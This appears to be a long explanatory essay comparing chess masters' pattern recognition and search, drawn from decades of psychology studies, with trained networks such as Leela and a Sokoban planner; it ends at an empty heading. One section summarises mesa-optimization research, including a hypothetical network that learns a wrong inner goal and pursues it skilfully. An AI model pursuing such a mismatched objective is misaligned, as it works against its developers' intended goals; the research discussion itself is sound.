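# Human expert intuition and deliberate search as an analogy for trained neural networks

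## What is being compared: recognition, search and trained networks

A skilled person can reach a good decision by recognising a familiar kind of situation, or by working out what each available action would lead to. Most experts do some of both. Psychologists have studied this mixture since the 1940s, above all in chess players. Researchers in artificial intelligence have borrowed the chess expert as a model for neural networks, which are programs that get their abilities from training instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. These researchers want to know whether a trained network has only very good quick judgement or has also learned to work things out internally.

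Suppose a grandmaster meets the same position twice, once with one second to move and once with ten minutes. With one second, the grandmaster sees that the enemy king has few defenders, recognizes a kind of position that has often led to a knight sacrifice, and plays the sacrifice almost immediately. With ten minutes, the same sacrifice probably comes to mind first, but the grandmaster then imagines the opponent taking the knight, then a check, then the king's two escape squares, finds that one of them is safe, and goes back to try a different check. The grandmaster may choose the same move both times, and someone who saw only the move could not tell which process had produced it.

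*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 training programme for AI safety researchers, compares a neural network to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The player is probably not searching, but their quick judgement developed over years of play, often through slow analysis, so it approximates what a search would have found. A player with ten minutes still uses recognition as well. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described a master who notices a similarity to a familiar situation and uses it to direct calculation towards promising lines.

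### Heuristics, search and a two-ply example

A heuristic is a quick rule or learned association that gives a move, or a value for a position, without working out the consequences, such as "put rooks on open files". Shannon thought that such rules were only statistically valid, and that a counterexample could probably be found for any of them.

Search means generating possible actions, following their consequences and comparing the results. Its depth is counted in plies. One ply is one move by one player, so a checkmate "in two moves" takes three plies. The moves and replies considered form a search tree that branches out from the current position. The branches usually stop well before the end of the game, so the positions at their tips need a score, or evaluation. The principal variation is the line of best play for both sides that the search has found.

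Shannon's simplest evaluation gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose material is level and White, to move, has three options. White can take a rook with the queen, though a black pawn guards it, take an unguarded pawn with the knight, or guard an unguarded white pawn that Black's bishop is attacking.

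| White's move | Score at once | Score after Black's reply | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook | +5 | −4 if the pawn takes the queen; +4 if the bishop takes White's pawn; +5 after a quiet move | −4 |
| Knight takes pawn | +1 | 0 if the bishop takes White's pawn; +1 after a quiet move | 0 |
| Guard the attacked pawn | 0 | −1 if the bishop takes it anyway; 0 after a quiet move | −1 |

Taking the rook is the best move by a wide margin in a one-ply search but the worst on the list in a two-ply search, because Black then takes the queen and 5 − 9 = −4. Black will pick the reply that makes the score lowest, so White should pick the move whose lowest score is highest. If f(i, j) is the evaluation after White's move i and Black's reply j, White chooses the i that maximises the minimum of f(i, j) over j. This minimax rule selects the knight capture here, worth 0, and the principal variation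 is knight takes pawn, bishop takes pawn.

The −1 in the bottom row is wrong for the same reason the +5 was. The count stops too early, just after Black's bishop has taken a guarded pawn. One ply later White takes the bishop and stands at +2, so Black would not take the pawn, and guarding it is also worth 0. Shannon noticed this problem in an exchange of queens, where White is a queen ahead for exactly one ply, and proposed scoring only quiet positions, which have no exchange in progress.

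The number of positions to examine grows quickly with search depth. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and three moves by each side give about a billion. At a millionth of a second per position, which Shannon called very optimistic, choosing a single move would take more than 16 minutes, and he still expected the resulting play to be weak. He therefore proposed another function to decide which moves to explore, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks and low scores for most other moves. Such a program uses one heuristic to choose which moves to search and another to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Whether a strong player relies on intuition or on search is therefore often the wrong question, since any search that is practical for a person or machine includes intuition or something that serves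 the same function.

### What a network is, and what one forward pass does

A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, on numbers that describe the input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output on. A single run through the fixed number of layers, from input to output, is called a forward pass. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from a target, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. Nobody writes the network's rules, and they are hard to read off the trained weights.

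*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a current chess network. Its input records which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares, and includes the previous seven positions. One output gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the other gives a probability for every move. A network that produces the first output is called a value network, and one that produces the second is called a policy network. Here the two share a body. They score positions and propose moves, the two jobs that Shannon assigned to hand-written heuristics.

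In normal use, such a network works inside a search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes this process in Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess program. Leela grows its tree by Monte Carlo tree search, which visits some branches far more often than others. The policy output guides which moves to explore, and the value output scores each position the search reaches. Moves get more visits if the policy output favors them strongly or if they have led to good results. The program then plays the most-visited move. In training, the policy output learns to match the search's visit counts, and the value output learns to predict how the game ended.

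Versions of Leela that use the Chessformer design have beaten Stockfish, the perennial champion among chess programs, in major computer tournaments. The network's strength without search is less clear. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) write that the best of these networks reach human master strength with a single forward pass, and they deliberately avoid the word "grandmaster". Chess ratings run from about 500 for weak players to about 3000 for the strongest people. One network that plays without tree search was rated 2895 against humans in fast online games but 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. Nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls.

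The first weakness in the comparison with a person is that a network's forward pass has a fixed length. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network runs the same 15 layers for an obvious recapture as for a deep mating attack, and extra time on the clock makes no difference unless another part of the program uses it.

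### Networks that are themselves optimizers

Search could, in principle, also take place inside those layers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low error. The paper calls it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the network it produces also searches, using an objective represented inside the network, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta") and its objective is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller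 agent inside it.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a network that never misses a checkmate could be a mesa-optimizer, which runs its own search, or it could find the moves without searching.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that Leela's network represents future moves along one line of play, but they did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. A network can therefore look ahead without meeting the full definition. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that the definition is too broad, because it might technically include an attention layer, a standard component of language models that scans many inputs and gives more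 weight to a few of them.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue that at least one real mesa-optimizer exists. It is a small network trained by trial and error on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Parts of the network's internal state hold the future path of each box. The weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, cut them back when they run into walls, and let the stronger of two conflicting paths suppress the weaker. Wiping the contents of these parts lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other parts. The network's inner objective also differs from the one used in training, though the mismatch is harmless here. Training slightly penalized every step, but the stored paths don't encode their length, and short paths tend to win only because they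 connect to the target sooner. The researchers consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

Mismatches of this sort are the main reason to care about the distinction. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and training would not distinguish between the two. The difference would show in new mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. If the program plans its routes using an inner objective of reaching red things, it will reach the red objects as skillfully as it reached doors in training. Its abilities would carry over to the new mazes, but it would use them to pursue the wrong goal. This is alarming in a more capable system, because its planning would be just as effective in pursuit of the wrong goal.

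A collection of heuristics has less to hold it on a wrong course. One would expect it to fail here and there, wherever some habit that usually helps happens to misfire. Sandmann and colleagues found failures of roughly this shape in Leela's network: puzzles in which the middle layers already favour the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, and the late layers replace it with something safer. A preference for safe play is sensible in most positions and ruinous in these. (The network does appear to look ahead in such puzzles, so it is a mixed case and not a specimen of pure heuristics.)

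The contrast has limits. A program that simply turns towards red would also reach the red objects in an easy maze, and could be distinguished from one that searches only where the route required a detour. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

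### Three claims inside one analogy

A comparison between a neural network and a chess expert may be about training, a single forward pass, or a whole system that can do more computation before answering, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim about training is that practice turns slow analysis into quick judgement. For Leela, the training procedure confirms that this is close to literally true, since the policy output learns from the visit counts of a search. But Miłosz and colleagues point out that visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player who will not be searching, and that the training games came from a player who was. When the network plays without search, it reaches kinds of positions that its training covered poorly. The training procedure also doesn't establish how the finished network processes a position, because the network may have learned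 the results of searching without learning to search.

The claim about a forward pass concerns the player with one second. In the AXRP podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner observes that people and hand-written programs of comparable strength have to search a lot, and asks whether networks manage without search or do something similar internally. Playing strength alone cannot settle that question. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), which classifies 84 recent groups of chess studies, does not count good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings and intervene on them, as was done with the Sokoban-playing network.

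A claim about a whole system is like a claim about the player with ten minutes. The complete Leela program certainly searches, but programmers wrote that search, so it is not mesa-optimization, and it doesn't show whether the network inside also searches. The distinction between system and network also matters for language models. A model that writes out a chain of thought, or reasoning text before its answer, runs a new forward pass for each piece of text, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says that a search of variable length is very unlikely within one pass, but that fairly complicated reasoning is possible over many.

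A network trained to play Sokoban shows that the distinction between one pass and time to think is not always sharp. The network is recurrent, so it reuses the same layers and carries its internal state from one step to the next. Showing it the opening position ten times before it had to act raised its solve rate by 4.7%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that it also learned during training to pace in circles before touching a box, which gives it more computation to solve the level.

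## Chess masters and recognised patterns, 1946–1996

The picture of the chess expert in these comparisons draws heavily on the work of Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychology student and international chess player who published his doctoral thesis in 1946. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed strong players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. Tape recorders were not yet available in Holland, so the experimenter wrote down the players' words as literally as possible. De Groot ran some sessions while foreign grandmasters were in the Netherlands for a tournament, and others on the ships that took the national teams to and from Buenos Aires in 1939.

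*Thought and Choice in Chess* (De Groot, 1965), the English edition, names the players. They were six grandmasters (including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe), four masters, two Dutch women's champions, five "experts" from the top class of Amsterdam club chess, and five weaker club players.

### What the players did with their time

Nineteen of de Groot's players saw Position A, which came from one of his own games. White can win by giving up a bishop for a knight. White wins material within a few moves if Black recaptures with a piece, and stands clearly better if Black recaptures with a pawn, because the pawn shuts in Black's own bishop. A player doesn't need to calculate very far to see this. De Groot thought the hard part was considering the exchange at all, because the bishop looked like White's strong attacking piece. Many of the weaker players never mentioned the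 move.

The records follow a common pattern. Players spent the first fifth or quarter of their time, about three minutes, working out who had more material, what was under threat, and what sort of plan might work. This phase would be much shorter in a real game, since the player has watched the position develop. They then made a series of short investigations, each starting from a possible move and following it until they reached a verdict, often no more than "no good either".

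Players kept returning to moves they had already examined. In 15 minutes on an endgame, the Dutch master Nico Cortlever began 14 investigations of seven different moves, five of them on the rook move he eventually played. De Groot called this pattern progressive deepening, because players tended to look further ahead or consider more of the opponent's replies when they returned to a move. Between investigations, players also changed their minds about the position as a whole. Cortlever at first found his position pleasant, but halfway through he remarked, "I do not stand well after all", and he later gave up a defensive plan to attack the king. The players were searching in the full sense, but their idea of what to look for changed as they searched.

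De Groot then compared five grandmasters with the five experts on Position A. His "half moves" are plies.

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Fresh starts | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Deepest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| All moves mentioned, for both sides | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |

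De Groot had expected the masters to calculate more deeply, but they did not. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did. Because the two groups calculated a similar amount, de Groot concluded that the grandmasters quickly saw what mattered in the position and which moves were worth calculating.

The average player also considered fewer than five of the 56 legal moves in Position A. The grandmasters mentioned only 35 moves in all, yet followed some lines to a depth of about seven plies. A search that small can work only if nearly all the possible moves are ruled out before it starts.

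The table is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that masters search no more than other players. It covers ten people and one position, which rewards the right idea more than long calculation. The deepest lines ranged from 5 to 10 plies among the grandmasters and from 3 to 10 among the experts, so a real difference of a ply or two might easily not show in the averages. De Groot noted that the grandmasters rarely concentrated for more than five to ten minutes, far less than they would have given a critical position in a tournament, and he took it for granted that a master can calculate deeper than an expert when necessary. The "experts" were also very good players, and the thinking of weaker players did look different. One of the women's champions considered nine different moves in 28 minutes and never returned to any of them, which de Groot counted as a weakness in how she organized her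 thinking. Later researchers repeated his counts with more players, and their results differed.

### A few seconds at the board

If a grandmaster's advantage lies in seeing what a position is about, it should show up almost at once. De Groot tested this in 1944. Cortlever picked 16 positions from obscure master games, and four players looked at each one, usually for two to ten seconds. They then took about half a minute to collect their thoughts, described what they had seen, and reproduced the position from memory. Euwe was the grandmaster and De Groot himself was the master, with his wife running the sessions. The other two players were an expert and a weaker club player.

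Players earned a point for each piece they put in its right place, lost points for errors, and got small bonuses for remembering relations between pieces. Over the 14 positions that de Groot kept, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, the expert 68% and the club player 51%. The two weaker players did worse even though they often had a second or so longer to look.

Both strong players remembered what pieces were doing better than where they stood. Euwe said that he always saw pieces "in complexes", such as a cramped king together with everything hemming it in. In one position he recalled that the black king was completely shut in, noticed that he had left a gap beside it, and worked out that a knight must be standing there. In another, the experimenter had mistakenly set up the board without one of Black's bishops. De Groot, as the subject, tried to put the bishop back.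 He ruled out one square after another because from there it would have attacked his pawn or blocked a line that he remembered as open.

De Groot attributed all this to experience, by which he meant a large and finely sorted stock of typical situations, each with its typical methods of play. He also saw that the advantage extends to calculation, because a player must take in each imagined position along the way, and the master sees the essentials of those faster too.

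### Chunks, glances and pauses

De Groot had shown that masters see positions in groups of pieces, but he could not tell where one group ended and the next began. William Chase and Herbert Simon, two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, found a way to identify these boundaries. Simon was also one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), they studied a master, a good amateur (Class A in the American rating system) and a beginner.

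They proposed that even a master's short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but that one item can be a whole familiar group of pieces, which they called a chunk. Short-term memory holds a label for the chunk, which gives access to the details in long-term memory. A master who can hold five labels, each standing for four or five pieces, can rebuild a board of more than twenty pieces.

Chase and Simon filmed players doing two tasks and timed the gap before they placed each piece. In the copying task, players had to reproduce a game position quickly on an empty board, glancing at the original as often as they liked. In the recall task, they saw a position for five seconds, then placed what they could remember with the original out of sight, repeating this until they had it right.

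In the copying task, when a player put down two pieces without looking back in between, the gap was seldom longer than two seconds. When the player did look back, the gap averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon assumed that each glance picks up one chunk, so in the recall task they took a pause of more than two seconds as a sign that the player had moved on to a new chunk.

This would be circular without a further check, so they recorded whether consecutive pieces in the sequence were related on the board by attack, defense, adjacency, or shared color or type. About 32% of all possible pairs have none of these relations, but among pairs that players put down within a single glance the share was under 3%. Adjacent pawns in a chain, one defending the other, make up less than 2% of possible pairs but 23% of those within a glance. The relations between pieces separated by short pauses in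 the recall task closely matched those within glances (a correlation of 0.89). Those for long pauses matched the relations between glances (0.91), where the pairs looked much more like random ones. Two quite different tasks thus produced similar chunk boundaries, which is good evidence that the chunks are real.

After a first look at middle-game positions of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. The master's score rose to 81% on a further set of positions that were not taken from the middle of an exchange. Recognizing the actual game made little difference, as he scored 83% on the positions he knew and 79% on the others.

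Then Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces over the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. This is the paper's most famous result because it rules out the obvious alternative explanation, that chess masters simply have better memories. The control is now standard in research on expertise, and researchers have tried it on language models. The original test was small, with each player seeing only four random positions in the recall task, two of them with middle-game material.

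The master recalled more chunks than the weaker players, which contradicted one prediction. If everyone's short-term memory has the same capacity, stronger players should recall larger chunks but no more of them. In middle games, the master's first chunk was larger, at 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner, but he also recalled 7.7 chunks on average, against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organize chunks into larger structures that their method could not detect, or might fill in some of the board from his general knowledge of where pieces usually stand.

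### From a chunk to a move

Chase and Simon extended this theory of memory into a theory of skill by attaching moves to the patterns. They treated each familiar pattern as the condition of a rule in another 1973 paper, quoted in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018). When the player recognizes the pattern, the rule brings an associated move into short-term memory "for consideration".

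Suppose that White's rook and queen are lined up on an open file that leads to a castled king. The player matches this group of pieces to a pattern in long-term memory, which brings a move to mind, perhaps the queen going down the file to give check. The player then imagines the position after the check. A familiar pattern in that position brings to mind the king's likely escape, and the position after the escape brings to mind another move. The player keeps calculating in this way until they recognize a position as good or bad, or lose track. Recognition supplies the moves at every step and helps the player judge the result, but the player still has to work through the sequence one move at a time.

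This account explains how de Groot's grandmasters could choose far better moves than his experts while calculating about as much. It also gives recognition the same role in human search that the policy output has in Leela's. A recognised pattern only suggests a move, which the player may reject after considering its consequences.

Chase and Simon also wrote that the associations come from years of practice, after which a player reaches by fast, unconscious perception what once took slow, deliberate reasoning. This is the three-part analogy's claim about training, applied to people decades before anyone applied it to networks. Their experiment doesn't test the claim, because it compared three players at different levels of strength and didn't follow any of them as they improved.

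### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

In 1973, Simon and a colleague, Kevin Gilmartin, tried to estimate how many patterns chess masters store, using a program called MAPP. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MAPP starts from a conspicuous piece and tries to recognize the group around it. If it succeeds, it stores a symbol for the group in short-term memory and moves on to another piece, until no conspicuous pieces are left or it has seven symbols. It then decodes the symbols and places the pieces on an empty board.

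Such a program recalls more of a position when it has more patterns in memory. MAPP recalled positions about as well as a good amateur, and Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its performance to estimate that matching a master would take 10,000 to 100,000 patterns. Most people who cite the estimate give it as 50,000, which is also roughly the number of words an educated adult knows.

A later simulation makes it clear why the range is so wide. For Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, a program called CHREST learned patterns from several thousand positions in grandmaster games, up to a total of 70,000, and took recall tests along the way. Its recall followed the formula

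P = a + b log N,

where P is the percentage of pieces recalled, N is the number of stored patterns, and a and b are constants. The fit was very close, accounting for more than 98% of the variation. Every tenfold increase in patterns therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If that number were 20, for example, a mistake of only 6 points about how much a master recalls would double or halve the estimate of N. Chase and Simon's master scored 62% on one set of positions and 81% on another, so a good deal depends on giving the player and the program comparable boards. The figure of 50,000 is best read as "tens of thousands".

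The count also depends on how a pattern is defined. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the number could be halved if the same chunk served for white and black pieces, and cut further if it served anywhere on the board. A bishop attacking a knight that a pawn defends, for example, is the same relation wherever it occurs.

Gobet and Simon tested this with mirrored positions. Reflecting a position from left to right preserves every attack and defense and, apart from castling rights, leaves the position just as good or bad for each side. But it moves pieces to unfamiliar squares, so a king castled on the usual side ends up on the other. If players store abstract relations, they should remember the mirrored position as well as the original. CHREST, which stores each pattern with its exact squares, recalled 65.4% of normal positions and 53.3% of those reflected left to right. Its recall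 fell only to 63.2% when the reflection swapped White's and Black's sides of the board, which disturbs typical patterns much less.

Gobet and Simon then showed the same kinds of position to 25 players, from strong amateurs to masters, and mirroring impaired their recall as well. They concluded that a chunk is a particular group of pieces on particular squares. Mastery therefore still requires tens of thousands of chunks. This part of a master's knowledge does not carry over fully even to a mirror image that poses the same problem.

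### Random boards again, and larger patterns

Gobet and Simon reviewed experiments done after Chase and Simon's that had used random boards as a control. They found that strong players generally keep some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions, so the famous result that the advantage disappears was slightly wrong. Chase and Simon could easily have missed it because they tested only three players on a few random boards each.

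This correction barely weakens the theory. A random arrangement sometimes contains a familiar pair or trio of pieces by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. CHREST showed the same effect: its recall of random positions rose gradually to 23.4% as its store of patterns grew. But the popular version of the finding, that a master recalls a random board no better than a beginner, is wrong.

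The small size of the chunks was a more serious problem. Chase and Simon's chunks held at most five or six pieces, while masters describe whole positions at once, naming the opening and the usual plans for both sides. Gobet and Simon proposed that patterns a player meets often grow into templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core and open slots that the player can fill quickly. In a familiar type of Sicilian Defense, the core might be the central pawns and the castled kings, and the slots might hold the squares of a knight or a rook, which vary from game to game. The player can then recall a large part of the board from one label, which would help explain how the 1973 master remembered more than his short-term memory should have allowed.

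Templates probably don't fully explain players' recall either. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma built boards from the quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. No single description fits such a board, but players recalled it about as well as a real position. When he swapped two quarters of one position, they remembered the displaced parts very badly. Players can evidently remember much of a position using small groups of pieces, provided the pieces are in their usual places.

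### What a recall score leaves out

Chase and Simon tested their players' memory for positions but never asked them to choose a move. Their experiments therefore did not test the step from a familiar pattern to a good candidate move, which is the part of their theory that matters most in a comparison with a policy network. Stronger players would remember more even if years of play improved their memory for positions and their choice of moves separately. Gobet and Simon themselves regarded a large store of patterns with responses attached as necessary for expertise under this theory, but not sufficient.

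The contents of the master's chunks are also a reason for caution. More than three-quarters of them were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one color, and some of the clusters were back-rank pieces that had often not moved. These features vary the least from game to game. They help a great deal in filling up a board, but a winning move tends to depend on what is unusual about the position. Chase and Simon also picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the master's positions, and in 11 of them he had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk. This fits the idea that chunks can suggest moves, although the evidence comes from one player and the experimenters chose the attacks.

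A short exposure does not isolate recognition either. De Groot admitted that even a few seconds allow a player to do much more than perceive and remember, as his own reports show. After seeing one position for five seconds, Euwe said that a capture with the rook deserved consideration, and it was the only winning move. De Groot, shown the same position, thought of the move that the player in the original game had chosen. This is the closest that any of these experiments came to showing that recognising a pattern brings a move to mind, and it relies on what two men said about their own thoughts. Euwe needed more time to trust the move he had found. He added that he now believed Black was winning, but that "just a minute ago I wouldn't have dared to say so". He scored a perfect 22 out of 22 for that position, and his score would have been the same if he had never thought of the capture.

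## The dispute over how much stronger players search, 1981–2012

For thirty-five years, psychologists had little evidence besides de Groot's counts on whether stronger players search more. In 1981 Neil Charness gave a larger group of players ten minutes to choose each move and found that the stronger ones did look further ahead. Their Elo ratings ran from 1284 to 2004. On that scale, Class B starts at 1600, Class A at 1800, experts at 2000, masters at 2200, international masters at about 2400 and grandmasters at about 2500. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reports that the players' average line was about half a ply longer for every additional 200 rating points.

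An increase of half a ply per 200 rating points adds up to nearly two plies across Charness's whole sample. This need not contradict de Groot, whose comparison began at about the level where Charness's sample ended. Charness suggested that search depth increases with skill up to about expert level and then stays flat. He later followed one Canadian player for nine years (Gobet and Charness, 2006, *Expertise in Chess*). The player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300 with no significant increase in depth, although the rate in Charness's sample would have predicted an increase of about 1.75 plies. One player's averages are noisy, but most of his improvement probably came from something other than deeper search.

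Dennis Holding, the psychologist who thought the figure of 50,000 patterns too high, also argued in a 1985 book and a 1992 article that de Groot's sample was too small to reveal real differences in search, and that Chase and Simon had built their theory of skill on the wrong foundation. In his alternative theory, SEEK ("search, evaluation, knowledge"), players choose moves by looking ahead and evaluating what they find. General knowledge of chess guides both steps, and players don't need a large store of specific patterns.

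Holding's best evidence was an experiment with Robert Reynolds in 1982. They showed players, from novices to experts, partly randomized positions for eight seconds, asked them to recall the pieces, and then gave them a few minutes to choose a move. The stronger players recalled no more than the weaker ones, and their quick evaluations were no better, but they chose better moves. If recall measures how many patterns a player recognizes, the stronger players' better moves must have come from something other than recognizing more patterns.

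In 1999 Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment and added a second recall test after the players had chosen their moves. This time the stronger players remembered more. Schultetus and Charness concluded that these players had formed new patterns while thinking, and took the result as support for pattern recognition. That interpretation seems generous, since the patterns appeared only after minutes of deliberate thought.

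### Recognition inside the search

In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) replied that Holding had criticized a theory nobody held. Chase and Simon had written in 1973 that a player recognizes patterns in each imagined position as well as in the starting one, so a recall test on the starting position can't show what the player would recognize three plies later. Holding had assumed that, in their theory, recognition supplies only the first move and a strong player's whole advantage lies in starting from better first moves.

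Gobet and Simon accepted some of Holding's other criticisms, including that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small. This was partly because the players had moved real pieces, which limited a chunk to what one hand could hold. When the experiment was run on a computer screen, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces. Holding had also objected that most chunks consist of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answered that pawns help a player see where other pieces belong, such as a knight on the square in front of an isolated pawn.

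They were most persuasive about what SEEK leaves out. Holding proposed that masters play well at speed by quickly identifying a goal and then searching selectively around it, but he didn't explain how they identify the goal or what makes the search selective.

If, as the reply held, recognition operates at every step of a search, the pattern theory doesn't predict whether strong players search more or less than weak ones. They might search more because patterns that quickly suggest good moves make a deep line easier to follow, or less because patterns that evaluate a position make it unnecessary to go on. In Leela's search, the policy output likewise suggests moves and the value output evaluates positions.

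Gobet tried to make the theory more definite in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), with a computer model called SEARCH. The model estimates how far and how fast a player with a given number of chunks would look ahead, but doesn't play chess itself. It assumes that each imagined move takes two seconds, that evaluating an unfamiliar position takes ten, and that the imagined board blurs over time. A line of search ends when the board is too blurred, when the player reaches a verdict, or when no further move comes to mind. In the model, search depth keeps increasing with skill, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

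With 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster has stored in memory, the SEARCH model gets 62% of its moves from templates, 23% from ordinary chunks and 15% from slower heuristics. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them in people.

### De Groot's position again

Gobet also had the data for a proper replication. In 1986, for a study on another subject, he had shown de Groot's Position A to 48 Swiss players who did not know it and recorded them thinking aloud for up to 30 minutes. The players formed four groups of 12, and the masters' ratings went up to 2450.

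| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Minutes before calculating | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Positions visited | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Average depth, in plies | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
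| Deepest line, in plies | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

Average search depth increased by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points, which supported Holding. The increase was close to Charness's figure, but without his ceiling at expert level. The groups did not differ reliably in how many positions they visited or in their deepest line, but masters spread their search over half as many first moves as Class A players. Masters also tended to go straight back to the move they had just examined, while Class A players were more likely to switch to another and return later.

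A Class A player searched the deepest line, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that the player kept going until he reached an endgame simple enough to understand because he could not judge the positions before it. A master would have stopped much earlier, so depth alone is a poor measure of skill.

Gobet then tried to separate search from everything else that a rating reflects. Ratings accounted for 29.2% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and still accounted for 17.6% after he controlled for average depth, deepest line and number of positions. The amount of search, as he measured it, therefore explained less than half of the stronger players' advantage. This does not show that recognition explained the rest, because he did not measure recognition directly. What players say aloud is also an imperfect record of what they calculate, so some of the remaining 17.6% may still reflect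 search.

### Positions that need deep search

A player with enough knowledge can settle Position A without looking more than nine plies ahead, so a strong player has little reason to search deeper. Results differed on other positions. When Saariluoma allowed players ten minutes on tactical problems, those rated around 2200 searched most, visiting 52 positions on average. The international master and grandmaster in his study visited only 23 and searched shorter lines.

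Campitelli (2003) addressed this by using harder problems in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*. He gave four players up to 30 minutes on each of three positions: one of de Groot's, a composed endgame, and a middlegame from a 1984 grandmaster game. The endgame and middlegame each had a single solution that required deep calculation, and he told the players that it existed.

| Average per position | Grandmaster (2550) | International master (2500) | Expert (2100) | Class B (1750) |
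|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 370 | 405 | 153 | 88 |
| Positions per minute | 12.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Average depth, in plies | 13.8 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Deepest line, in plies | 25.0 | 23.7 | 17.7 | 10.5 |

Here the stronger players searched more by every measure in the table. Average depth increased by about 2.4 plies per 200 points, four times the Swiss figure, and the grandmaster followed one line for 39 plies. Many of the visits were repeats, but the grandmaster still examined 182 different positions and the Class B player about 59. Gobet had thought people might be unable to process more than about eight positions a minute, and only two of his 48 players had gone faster, but both of Campitelli's masters easily did.

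With only four players, the exact slope means little. The large number of positions they searched is harder to dismiss, partly because it does not depend on the two specially chosen problems. Given de Groot's own position and instructions, Campitelli's grandmaster visited 310 positions. Max Euwe, a stronger player, had visited 25 around 1939 and stopped after seven minutes. Campitelli thinks some of de Groot's players had trouble treating the task as a real game. De Groot had to remind two of them to do so, and one never noticed an elementary threat.

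Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, concluded that earlier research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search, and that players adapt their method to the task. Their conclusion fits both the small search trees in Position A and the large ones in the hard problems. It also means no single number describes how deeply a grandmaster searches, which makes it difficult to compare a human figure with a network's.

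The largest of the later replications, Connors, Burns and Campitelli's *Expertise in Complex Decision Making* (2011), supports a more modest conclusion. It recorded six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five Class A players on two positions. The two stronger groups searched faster than the two weaker groups, and all four searched substantially faster than the players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still thought their findings supported de Groot's overall conclusions and the pattern theory. We would expect faster search if recognition supplies the moves, but a player who was simply better at calculating would also search faster.

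### Taking away the time

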